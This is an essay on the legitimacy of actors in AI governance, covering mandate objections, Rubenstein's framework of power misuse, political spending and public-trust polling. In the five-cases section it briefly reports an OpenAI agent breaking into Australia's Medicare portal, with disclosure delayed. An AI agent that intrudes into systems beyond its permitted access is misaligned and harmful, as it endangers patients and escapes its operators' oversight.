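David Sacks is a useful test case because he has been both an official and an investor. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The next month, according to Fortune (2025), Sacks argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

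Neither complaint is about elections, but the one about manufactured distrust is close to the mandate objection. If donors created the public's support for the advocates, that support is poor evidence that people freely accept what the advocates say on their behalf. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls show that the worry is common, but not where it came from. The donors may well have influenced some people, but companies also pay to influence opinion, and it would be odd to call the public's enthusiasm for chatbots fake for that reason.

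Other people soon turned the charge against Sacks. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* mocked him for worrying about everyone's regulatory capture except his own, since he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the watchdog Revolving Door Project, accuses him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit. Sacks could answer that an elected president chose him, whereas no voter or elected official chose the donors. That difference is real, but it doesn't answer the complaint about his investments, nor does it affect Weiss-Blatt's findings about the donors, which have to be judged on the evidence.

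Trump has gone further than his adviser. Hendrix quotes him as saying in September 2026 that there were "a lot of negative forces" bringing up safety "that shouldn't be bringing it up". Winning an American election gives Trump the authority to reject a slowdown, but it doesn't entitle him to decide who may ask for one.

Critics of the industry also question who gets to speak for humanity. O'Sullivan complained in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that the people building AI had cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians" and that effective altruists had spread their priorities through money and access to power. The table compares Sacks and O'Sullivan with six other critics, using the statements in which each raised the objection or a similar one.

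| Critic | Whom they challenged | Same test for their own side? | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, presidential adviser and investor | Safety groups' donors; Anthropic | Not in those attacks; others raised his investments | Liability law can discipline companies |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Heads of AI companies, himself included; any single government | Yes | Joint oversight by governments would take years |
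| Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | AI developers | In part; he cited a poll of 2,000 Americans | His institute had at least asked people |
| AI Now Institute | AI companies; people who warn of extinction; two US administrations | No | Nurses, parents and workers know their own fields |
| AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp) | AI executives; people who put the far future first, and their funders | No | Parliaments, workplaces and communities should decide |
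| O’Sullivan, University College Cork | Heads of AI companies; effective altruists | No | Community projects grow out of lived experience |
| Lovely, journalist | Amodei and other developers | Indirectly; the public decision he wants could go against him | He asks for a public choice and no power for himself |
| Landemore and Tang, who propose a world assembly | Developers and governments; Landemore also challenged economists and forecasters | Yes; Landemore grants that the first draft under her plan would have limited legitimacy | Later rounds could correct it |

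A "no" in the third column is weak evidence of a double standard, because most people who write an article about somebody else's power don't examine their own. Refusing to answer when asked about their own power would be much stronger evidence.

AI Now criticises almost everybody with power over AI, including the US government, which it says has acted as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump. But it doesn't ask who authorized AI Now to say which nurses, parents and workers deserve a hearing. It could answer that it wants those people to speak for themselves, and AlgorithmWatch could say the same about the communities it studies. This is a good answer, but safety advocates such as Bengio, who want the public to have a stronger say, can also give it. AlgorithmWatch also complains about the "outsized resources" behind the extinction debate, so it is fair to ask who funds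 AlgorithmWatch and how much influence those funders have.

O'Sullivan does better than the table suggests, because one of the alternatives he recommends would pass the test he sets for others. The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, which works for Indigenous control of data, has a mandate from the chiefs of the Assembly of First Nations. Most of the feminist, worker-led and low-energy technology projects he also praises could not name anyone who gave them a mandate.

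Amodei applies the objection to himself, but his reasons for delay are hard to reconcile with his principles. According to Castro, he wrote in November 2026 that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. In February he had declined, for the time being, to give representative government a role in Claude's constitution because legislatures are slow, which is an argument from efficiency. Perhaps he would say that a chatbot's principles matter less than the governance of AI as a whole. If so, he should explain to the public which decisions are important enough to wait for legislatures to make.

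Lovely asked Amodei whether any country's public would choose to build a technology meant to replace its labor. He also asked whether any public would allow recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) if a citizens' assembly or a Brexit-scale referendum could decide. He clearly expects the answer to be no. But people who call referendums can lose them, as David Cameron did over Brexit, so Lovely's proposed procedure would test his own claim about the public as well as Amodei's.

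Landemore comes closest to applying the objection evenly. "We Must Act Now", the letter by economists and AI researchers that Görgen criticised, calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. Landemore notes that society appears in it only as a beneficiary and asks, "Who is 'we'?" She makes a similar complaint about two well-known forecasts, neither of which addresses what ordinary people want. In her view, *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, treats the public as a population for elites to protect, and *Europe 2031* treats it at best as an audience to mobilize behind a plan made in Brussels and in boardrooms.

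### One critic and the whole debate

A critic can use the objection selectively without making the debate one-sided, because other critics may use it against the people the first one spared. A debate can also become one-sided without any critic being a hypocrite. If nine journalists covered campaign groups and one covered companies, all ten could ask fair questions, and readers would still think that mainly the campaigners lacked a mandate. The remedy would be for more journalists to question companies, not for the nine to stop questioning campaigners.

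AI companies face the objection as well as safety advocates. Anderson Cooper put it to Amodei on national television. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Five days later Karpf (2026) replied, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that supervisors inside banks have authority only because the government requires them to be there. He also doubts the independence of METR, the safety evaluator that Amodei had named as an example. In the same week Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of November the objection was common enough for Bolt to defend Amodei's answer to it.

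All eight critics in the table challenged companies in some way. Five challenged safety advocates or their funders, and three challenged governments. Eight prominent people are not a representative sample, so these counts can't show how often anyone asks the question across the debate, but they do show that critics from very different camps ask it of companies.

The safety advocates Nate Soares and Max Tegmark signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026. It accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Rumman Chowdhury, who is known for her work on AI ethics, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. Some signatories have AI businesses of their own, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs River AI.

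The statement singles out Anthropic. According to the introduction, Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to advance its commercial and political ambitions. This is a fair reason for unequal treatment, because people who say they act for everyone invite questions about whether everyone agreed. It may also explain why campaigners who invoke humanity hear the objection more often than a lobby that openly works for its members. Differences in power may justify unequal treatment too. But if critics questioned only those who claim to serve humanity, a company could avoid the question by never mentioning humanity, while building the same models.

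None of the eight asked ethics critics to show a mandate. The hardest questions about who those critics represent have come from people in or close to their field. Táíwò asked why a journalist thought a professor could speak for a poor neighbourhood, and Birhane and her colleagues counted how many papers on AI ethics left out the people AI harms.

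## Whether the demand for a mandate should grow with power

A frontier developer can change the risks other people live with, while a campaigner who wants it to stop has to persuade someone first. No one elected either, but it seems reasonable to expect more of the developer. In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, Rubenstein makes the fullest argument for judging unelected groups by their power. She thinks critics should examine how groups like Oxfam use their power rather than object that no one elected them.

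### Conflict minerals and health insurance

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform that President Obama signed in July 2010, requires companies to show that the minerals in their products either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or did not contribute to the conflict there. Two campaign groups, ENOUGH in the United States and Global Witness in Britain, wrote the section with John Prendergast of the International Crisis Group. They also helped shape the list of speakers when regulators discussed how to apply it, although ENOUGH denies being involved in that event.

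Academics and activists in both countries had warned that mining companies would leave Congo rather than comply, and that tens of thousands of miners would lose work. They also thought the mineral trade did little to drive the war. Rubenstein concludes that they were probably right. Congolese civil society groups estimated that the clause had significantly harmed between 5 and 12 million people, including miners' dependents. ENOUGH disputes this. The evidence comes from the first few years after the law passed.

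Her other case is a report on Ghana's national health insurance that Oxfam and three Ghanaian organizations published in March 2011. Official figures implied that the scheme covered 62 percent of Ghanaians, but the report said the true figure could be as low as 18 percent. It called for free care funded mainly by taxes. The insurance authority accused Oxfam of trying to "tarnish a home grown African initiative", but later changed its method and produced a much lower estimate.

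Nobody elected Oxfam, ENOUGH or Global Witness, so the lack of an election can't explain why Oxfam seems to have behaved much better than the other two.

### Why representation is the wrong test

A group can only be a bad representative if it represents someone, and people disagree about when a group does. If it depends on what the group says about itself, any group can escape criticism by denying that it represents anyone. In one survey, fewer than a tenth of the organizations claimed to speak for the global South or its NGOs. If it depends on what the audience believes, the group cannot control whether it counts as a representative. If it depends on whether the group tells others what some people want or need, most campaigns qualify, though Oxfam's report, for example, was just as much a set of factual claims about insurance. The 2023 statement on extinction raises the same difficulty,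 because its signatories warned of a danger to everyone without claiming to speak for everyone.

Campaign groups do more than represent people. They put local organizations in touch with officials, add evidence to public debates and press politicians to keep their promises. Ghana's government had come to power promising universal health insurance, so Oxfam was partly holding it to its own mandate.

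Rubenstein's third reason is that a group may do harm by trying to represent people as well as it can. Foreign charities often know less than local organizations, and the people they speak for can't punish them. She quotes Michael Edwards, who said that if the NGOs that protested in Seattle turned out to be wrong about trade, farmers who had never heard of them would suffer. A group in this position should often step aside and support someone with a better claim. Montanaro wants critics to hold these groups to a representative's obligations, but that could encourage the groups to do more of a job that others should be doing.

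### Four misuses of power

Rubenstein says these groups hold "quasi-governmental power", meaning power to shape what coercive institutions do, directly or through public opinion. She describes four ways they can misuse it, roughly in order of importance.

Most obviously, a group should not seriously damage the basic interests of any poor or marginalized person, and its campaign should do such people more good than harm overall. The case of Global Witness, which published a good deal of research on Congo, suggests that careful research may not be enough to prevent such harm.

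The next is displacement, or crowding out people with a better claim to be heard. ENOUGH and Global Witness wrote the clause and influenced who spoke about it, which helped to exclude Congolese organizations that would probably have represented the miners better. Lawmakers went without those organizations' knowledge, and the organizations missed a chance to gain experience and contacts. She adds that taking part in decisions about one's own life is valuable in itself. Displacement can also be unintentional, as when the World Bank kept referring to "the Oxfam report", which annoyed its Ghanaian co-authors. A group accused of displacement can't defend itself by saying it never claimed to represent anyone.

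The third misuse is cultivating or keeping a capacity for arbitrary interference, the ability to affect people significantly without any pressure to take their interests and wishes into account. A group can commit this misuse without using that ability. If Congress had invited ENOUGH to write the clause and ENOUGH had declined because it was busy, Congolese organizations would still have had a reason to avoid displeasing it. One of their leaders, Eric Kajemba, said the organizations were unhappy with both groups but ready to work with them because the groups were "very influential". Oxfam had much less of this power in Ghana, a stable democracy where officials and local organizations could contest what it said.

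The last is low-balling, which means making an offer that leaves the weaker side better off but that it would refuse in fairer circumstances. For example, someone might pay $100 for a $15 shovel after a snowstorm. Oxfam would have low-balled its partners if it had used its money to get more say over the report than they had, since they may not have been able to pay for it alone. An Oxfam official in Ghana said Oxfam and its partners had worked as equals, and an official from one of the partners agreed in some respects. Rubenstein advises only being wary of low-balling, because withdrawing the offer can leave the weaker side with nothing.

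*Jennifer Rubenstein* (2009), a blog post about a workshop on an early version of Rubenstein's argument, records objections from two philosophers. Kit Wellman said that these groups coerce nobody and get a hearing because their arguments are strong, so they should not have to meet the standards of a representative any more than The Economist should. Julia Driver suggested that moral concerns carry their own authority. Rubenstein replied that a group can be wrong about what morality requires, so it is always regrettable, though sometimes unavoidable, when someone makes decisions about other people's fundamental interests without being accountable to them. Wellman is right about a group that only publishes reports, but ENOUGH and Global Witness wrote part of a law, which the state then enforced.

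A more serious problem is that displacement means crowding out *more legitimate* representatives, and nobody can identify those without a view of what makes a representative legitimate. So even in Rubenstein's own theory, acceptance and authorization, including by election, still matter, if only for deciding whom a campaigner should make room for.

### From charities to AI

Rubenstein wrote about international charities and said only that she suspected some of her arguments apply to other actors. She did not apply them to AI, and doing so requires two changes. First, her principles protect poor and marginalized people, but rich people can't opt out of a catastrophe either, so the principles should protect everyone who bears the effects of an action without having agreed to it. Second, the principles must cover power exercised directly, because charities exercise theirs through the state,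 whereas an AI developer can affect people without any new law.

Actors in the AI debate do four quite different things:

| Action | What it does to people who never agreed | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | May alarm or mislead them, but they can ignore it | Mostly, though a false alarm costs trust |
| Lobbying | Changes the rules they may have to live under, if officials agree | Usually, by a later law |
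| Building | Exposes them to a model's risks and benefits | A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but can't recall published weights or undo a catastrophe |
| Coercing | Makes them obey or pay a penalty | Governments can repeal a law, but can't give back the years it was in force |

The more an action affects people who never agreed to it, and the harder it is to undo, the stronger the mandate it should need. A warning needs no mandate, while coercion needs the strongest one because people can't refuse to obey. Bystanders can't refuse the risk from a dangerous model either, so although its developer isn't coercing anyone, it should at least need permission from a body those bystanders can hold to account. This needn't mean an election for every training run. Nobody elected Oxfam in Ghana, and it did little harm there because other people could challenge it.

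One objection is that power is hard to recognize in advance. ENOUGH was a campaign group with no authority over anyone, and a standard based on its visible power might have required little of it until Congress passed its clause. Critics should therefore also consider how much power a campaign would have if it succeeded. People need no mandate to campaign for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but they should consider its effects more carefully than people who ask companies to publish test results. Imposing the ban would require a mandate.

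### The people who would pay for a ban

A successful ban would harm some people. A patient might die of a disease that a more advanced AI system would have helped to cure, without having agreed to wait. If the advocates were wrong about the danger, such patients would suffer for the mistake, much as Edwards said farmers would. Advocates couldn't escape responsibility by pointing out that governments had imposed the ban, because ENOUGH could say the same about Congress.

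Their best reply is that the danger is much greater than the harm a ban would do. Suppose a ban led to ten million deaths that AI would have prevented (an invented figure). That is 0.12 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, so the ban would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, so the ban would have to remove about a third of that risk. The median AI expert put it at 3 percent, so removing a twenty-fifth would be enough.

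This calculation covers only the second half of Rubenstein's first principle, which compares total benefits and harms. The first half protects each person's basic interests, and the ten million would have a strong complaint under it. If an advocate replied that they had missed a benefit but nobody had harmed them, that distinction would mean little to someone who is dying. A policy of racing ahead would probably also leave some people badly harmed. If every option violates the first half, that half can't determine which one to choose.

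Advocates can add that a ban, unlike extinction, could be reversed. This is a strong argument for accepting some delay, and the 2025 statement would prohibit only superintelligence, so doctors could keep using existing models. But its signatories want scientific agreement and strong public support before the ban ends. If either never came, the ban could become permanent.

### Who can stop a model, and who pays for politics

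Developers have the most direct power, since they decide what to train and when to release it. Governments can overrule them. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover when developers of general-purpose models break its rules. Safety advocates and ethics critics can't start or stop a training run, though some advocates work for developers and could refuse to help.

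Money is only one kind of power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also distinguish epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. But money is the easiest to count, and far more of it is spent on building AI than on arguing about it. In September Basu wrote that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections) spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the whole 2026 election cycle, about a quarter of 1 percent of the sum OpenAI was seeking.

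Two networks account for most of the election spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. The figures come from a spending tracker's pages on the two networks, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation Needed's *Public First*:

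| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on congressional races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Spent on the Bores race | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |
| Largest named donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic employees, $3.2 million |

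Public First seems to have spent more than it raised, presumably because spending appears in public records sooner than donations do. Its parent group, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Most of its donors are unknown because the law doesn't require it to name them. Leading the Future also has an affiliate that doesn't have to name its donors.

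By late June, groups on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million on elections and those on the industry side $22 million, according to Fortune (2026), although Leading the Future later pulled ahead of Public First. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for secure AI, was therefore wrong about elections when he complained that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

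Steinhauser's complaint is more accurate about lobbying. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), which quotes him, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Legis1 reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, on the safety side, spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and about January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent roughly $18 million in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is imperfect because companies lobby on many subjects, and some ask for more regulation.

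Safety and ethics work depends more on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and in October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to a program called Humanity AI. The program covers the concerns of ethics critics, who therefore have wealthy supporters too. But it also covers education, culture and jobs, so the two totals don't show which side has more money.

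### One company on several sides

Anthropic builds frontier models, lobbies on them and is the largest known funder of the main political network that wants to restrain them. It has given Public First Action $40 million on the condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic (2026)). The condition has a limited effect, because a group that pays for public education with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PACs (Sledge (2026)), and several of his employees also gave.

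OpenAI is divided too. Its president, Greg Brockman, is among the main donors to Leading the Future, while its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". The tracker lists $250,000 for Public First under Google DeepMind, presumably from employees. Google has also sponsored research on bias.

A senator who hears from Anthropic's lobbyist, a Public First campaigner and an Anthropic employee who signed the letter has not necessarily heard from three independent sources, though the employee may sincerely disagree with the company and the company may sincerely want rules that bind it. In spring 2026, the lobbyist's subjects included export controls and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Rules on both could help or hurt Anthropic's competitors. Each speaker should say who pays them, and the senator should look for people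 with no stake in any developer.

### Five cases from 2026

The table applies Rubenstein's four misuses to one case for each kind of actor. The judgements are rough, and the reasons follow.

| Case | Harm to basic interests | Displacement | Arbitrary interference | Low-balling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government: the White House accord | Indirect at most | Serious | Serious for people abroad | Possible |
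| Developer: OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal | A risk of it | Some | Serious | None |
| Industry lobby: Leading the Future against Bores | None shown | Some | Serious | None |
| Safety side: Public First for Bores | None shown | Some | Some | None |
| Ethics critics: a paper that used an organizer's testimony | None | Slight | Very little | None |

The president and the companies signed the accord after a closed-door lunch, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Foreign governments were absent, although American AI agents had already broken into at least one foreign public system. Brockman attended, and he and his wife had given $25 million the previous year to a political committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI would probably have been invited without the donation, but an Australian patient has no comparable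 way to get the president's attention. The US government can still choose whether to regulate the companies, and people abroad can't make it consider their interests.

On the same day, Trump promised that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities" as they built data centers. A town that has lost its main employer might accept a data center that it would refuse if it had other jobs. The company could be low-balling the town, depending on how much it offers and whether the town could realistically refuse.

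In Australia, OpenAI's agent put a public health system at risk without anyone's consent. The Australian government had the best claim to protect patients, but it could not respond sooner because OpenAI delayed telling it. Rubenstein holds groups responsible for a capacity to interfere if they knowingly build or keep it. OpenAI didn't intend the break-in, but it knew that its agents were powerful, and employees had warned managers about poor monitoring.

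Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on Bores's candidacy, by Sledge's count, or about $27 for each resident of the district. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that money from AI companies and their investors drowns out ordinary Americans. That argument is only partly convincing in this race. The voters still decided the result (Bores lost), and the attacks seem mainly to have made Bores better known, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). But other candidates and local issues had to compete for attention with a quarrel between two AI companies' backers.

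Leading the Future's unspent money may matter more. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the network held $31.5 million at the end of June, and it still had just over $20 million after the election. Legislators considering an AI bill know the network could spend this money against them, so it can influence them without spending any, much as ENOUGH influenced Kajemba's colleagues. In the general election the network spent mostly on safe seats, where money rarely changes the result but may earn the winner's gratitude. Public First's lead super PAC held only about $494,000 at the end of June, though its parent group may have had much more. The two networks used much the same methods, so any condemnation of those methods should apply to both.

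The ethics case is much milder. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* uses Tawana Petty's public testimony, but its researchers offered her no bargain and have almost no power over her life. If a regulator who had read the paper invited them to explain what Detroit's communities need, they could easily end up speaking in her place, but they could avoid this by passing the invitation on to her.

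## Whether public trust can replace a vote

Organizations that poll people about AI sometimes say the public has given a mandate. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says a poll of 2,000 Americans signals "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders". Fathom's *AI Governance: What Americans Really Want*, which covers a survey from spring 2026, concludes that "The mandate is there". The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) finds a "strong public mandate" for national and international regulation.

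In these surveys, pollsters found that people agreed with a policy. Its supporters can cite that agreement when they argue for it, but a survey isn't a vote and doesn't give anyone permission to carry the policy out.

### Trust without permission

Trust and authorization can exist without each other, because trust is a belief about someone and authorization is something people do. A woman who trusts her neighbor with her house keys has not allowed the neighbor to sell the house. She might also authorize a lawyer to sign documents for her without particularly trusting the lawyer.

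People can trust an AI regulator without having any power to remove its leaders. Most Kenyan adults trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), but they could not remove a European commissioner if they changed their minds. Only 22 percent of Greeks trust their own country to regulate AI, but Greek law still binds them, and they can vote out the government.

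Survey answers can also be uninformed. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that fewer than half of Indian adults had heard even a little about AI, while 89 percent trusted India to regulate it, so more than a third must have trusted their country to regulate something they didn't say they had heard of. In the Melbourne study, 83 percent of people knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country, but 43 percent considered the current safeguards sufficient.

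An election gives the winner authority even if many voters are as ignorant as survey respondents or choose carelessly, because voters accept the procedure and can correct a mistake at the next election. A survey gives no one that authority, so it matters more whether the respondents understood the subject.

Whom people choose to make decisions about AI also varies with what they know about it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results of the Future of Life Institute's poll, which tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do. Those who did well on the test most often wanted international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, while those who did badly most often chose the technology companies building it.

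### How the actors compare

Pew's survey is the most useful for comparing governments. The Melbourne study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), also covers companies and universities. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped pay for it, though the university team worked independently.

The public relations firm Edelman (2026) measures trust in institutions generally, without reference to AI. Richard Edelman started the firm's annual "trust barometer" because of the 1999 protests in Seattle, which also led to the question about Oxfam. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted to compare trust in NGOs with trust in business, government and the media.

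Two American surveys asked more directly who should be in charge. One is by Fathom, and the other is by the RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*.

| Survey | When and where | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | January to April 2025; 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus 3,605 Americans | Trust in each to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively" | Medians: own country 55%, EU 53%, US 37%, China 27% |
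| Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025; 48,340 people in 47 countries | Confidence in each "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public" | Moderate or high, in advanced and emerging economies: big technology companies 64% and 84%; government 58% and 65% |
| Edelman | Published January 2026; about 34,000 people in 28 countries | How much people trust business, government, media and NGOs | Average of the four: 57% overall, 80% in China, 47% in the US |
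| Fathom | Spring 2026; United States | Whom people trust to govern AI | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
| RAND | March and April 2025; 2,000 American adults | Whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI | "None of the above" was the most popular answer |

Pew's medians give every country equal weight, so Greece counts as much as India, and the 53 percent median for trust in the EU is not the share of humanity that trusts it. Pew also surveyed nobody in China. Trust in the United States varies widely between countries, which its median doesn't show. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trust the United States to regulate AI, while people in 14 other countries, including most of the European ones, broadly distrust it.

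In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most countries, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. Confidence in the technology seems to follow a similar pattern. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. The change of president seems the most likely explanation.

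If the right to decide depended on trust, companies would rank above governments on the Melbourne figures, and elected officials would rank last on Fathom's. However, the Melbourne researchers asked whom people trusted to develop and use AI, which companies already do. When they asked who should regulate it, 76 percent of people supported international law, 69 percent the government and existing regulators, and 65 percent the industry. People could support several of these at once, and many did.

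"Independent experts", the top choice in Fathom's survey, also doesn't refer to a specific person or group. Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan both qualify by most standards, but they disagree about whether governments should restrict AI development because of extinction risk. Respondents who trusted "experts" did not have to choose between them.

Edelman's results show why trust should not be treated as authority to make decisions for the public. Edelman (2026) reports that even people with an "insular" outlook, who are wary of those unlike themselves, mostly trust scientists (74 percent) and neighbors (61 percent), while only 43 percent trust government leaders. Being trusted more than government leaders does not entitle neighbors to regulate AI.

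### Why safety groups and ethics critics are missing

None of these surveys included a question about Pause AI, the Center for AI Safety, AlgorithmWatch or the AI Now Institute by name, and no other published survey seems to have done so. Bryson Gillette came closest with "AI researchers at non-profits", who ranked third among the sources people would trust for guidance on AI safety, after university researchers and international bodies. One in five people trusted nobody. The non-profit category could include both a safety researcher and a scholar of discrimination, so neither side can cite the result as evidence that the public trusts it in particular.

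A survey by GovAI (2019), a research group on AI governance, found that Americans trusted technology companies and NGOs more than the government to manage AI. The organizations in the survey included Facebook and the Partnership on AI, a body founded by technology companies, so the results are weak evidence of how people see independent campaigners.

A poll question about the campaign groups might not reveal much, because people can't accept or reject a group's claim to speak for them if they have never heard of the group. Akshyae Singh of the Frame Fellowship told Transformer that outside Silicon Valley and Washington the usual response to the movement is "Who are you guys?" But until pollsters ask, safety advocates and ethics critics have evidence only that people share some of their views, not that people accept them as representatives.

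Americans agree much more about what should happen with AI than about who should do it. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully but agreed little on who should regulate it. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion yet, but some respondents may have meant it literally.

### How far the wording moves the answer

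Fathom asked the same people two questions about slowing down AI. When the question mentioned no trade-off, 83 percent supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understood the risks better. When respondents had to choose between international coordination and the United States keeping full control of its own path, 49 percent chose coordination and 41 percent chose full control. The second question adds a method and a trade-off, so the results aren't directly comparable. But "Pacing the Frontier" and the proposal by Landemore and Tang both depend on international coordination, so their supporters should cite the 49 percent at least as readily as the 83 percent.

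Poll results also depend on the answers offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82 percent of likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that people can control it. The Future of Life Institute offered several options, from never developing such AI to developing it as fast as possible, and 64 percent chose one of the two most cautious. The samples and dates differ, but the format probably explains some of the gap, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them.

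Two polls from September 2026 show how easily each side could choose one that supports its position. In the first, reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters backed the proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the second, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the first poll, and a company the second.

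Questions about trust in companies vary even more:

- 61 percent of Americans trusted technology companies to govern AI, in Fathom's survey.
- 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, in a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup that Semafor reports.
- Between 8 and 18 percent of likely voters, depending on party, trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", in a late 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress that Common Dreams reports.

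Trust figures can also depend on how researchers combine the answers. The Melbourne figure of 64 percent for big technology companies in advanced economies includes people with "moderate" confidence, and only 30 percent had high confidence.

Some poll respondents seem to agree with opposing positions. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 52 percent of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

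Comparing actors within one survey is therefore safer than comparing them between surveys. In an earlier wave, Fathom (2025) found 56 percent trust in independent experts, 50 percent in technology companies and 35 percent in the federal government. All three figures were well below the 2026 figures, but the order was the same.

Americans favor caution on AI across many different question wordings. In one poll, 64% said AI is moving too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026), and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But Altman and Amodei also say they want people to stay in control, so a poll like this can't show which of them, if either, the public would choose to speak for it.

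### The best evidence available

Defenders of polling can reply that nobody is about to hold a world election on AI, so critics who accept only votes will have no way to find out what most of humanity thinks. Surveys can reach people who stay at home on election day and people whom the relevant elections leave out, such as Nigerians affected by American decisions. A good random sample of Frankfurt's foreign residents might well reflect their views better than an election in which 6.2 percent voted.

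This is a strong reply, and it fits Saward's test of acceptance. But that test requires people to be free to refuse, and some of the highest trust figures come from places where they aren't. In Edelman's results, China and the United Arab Emirates tie for first at 80 percent, and Japan is last at 38. Chinese respondents may sincerely approve of institutions that have overseen decades of growth, but they may also be careful about what they tell a stranger, and a survey can't easily separate the two. This is less of a problem in Norway, where someone who tells a pollster that the government is trustworthy is probably just giving an opinion.

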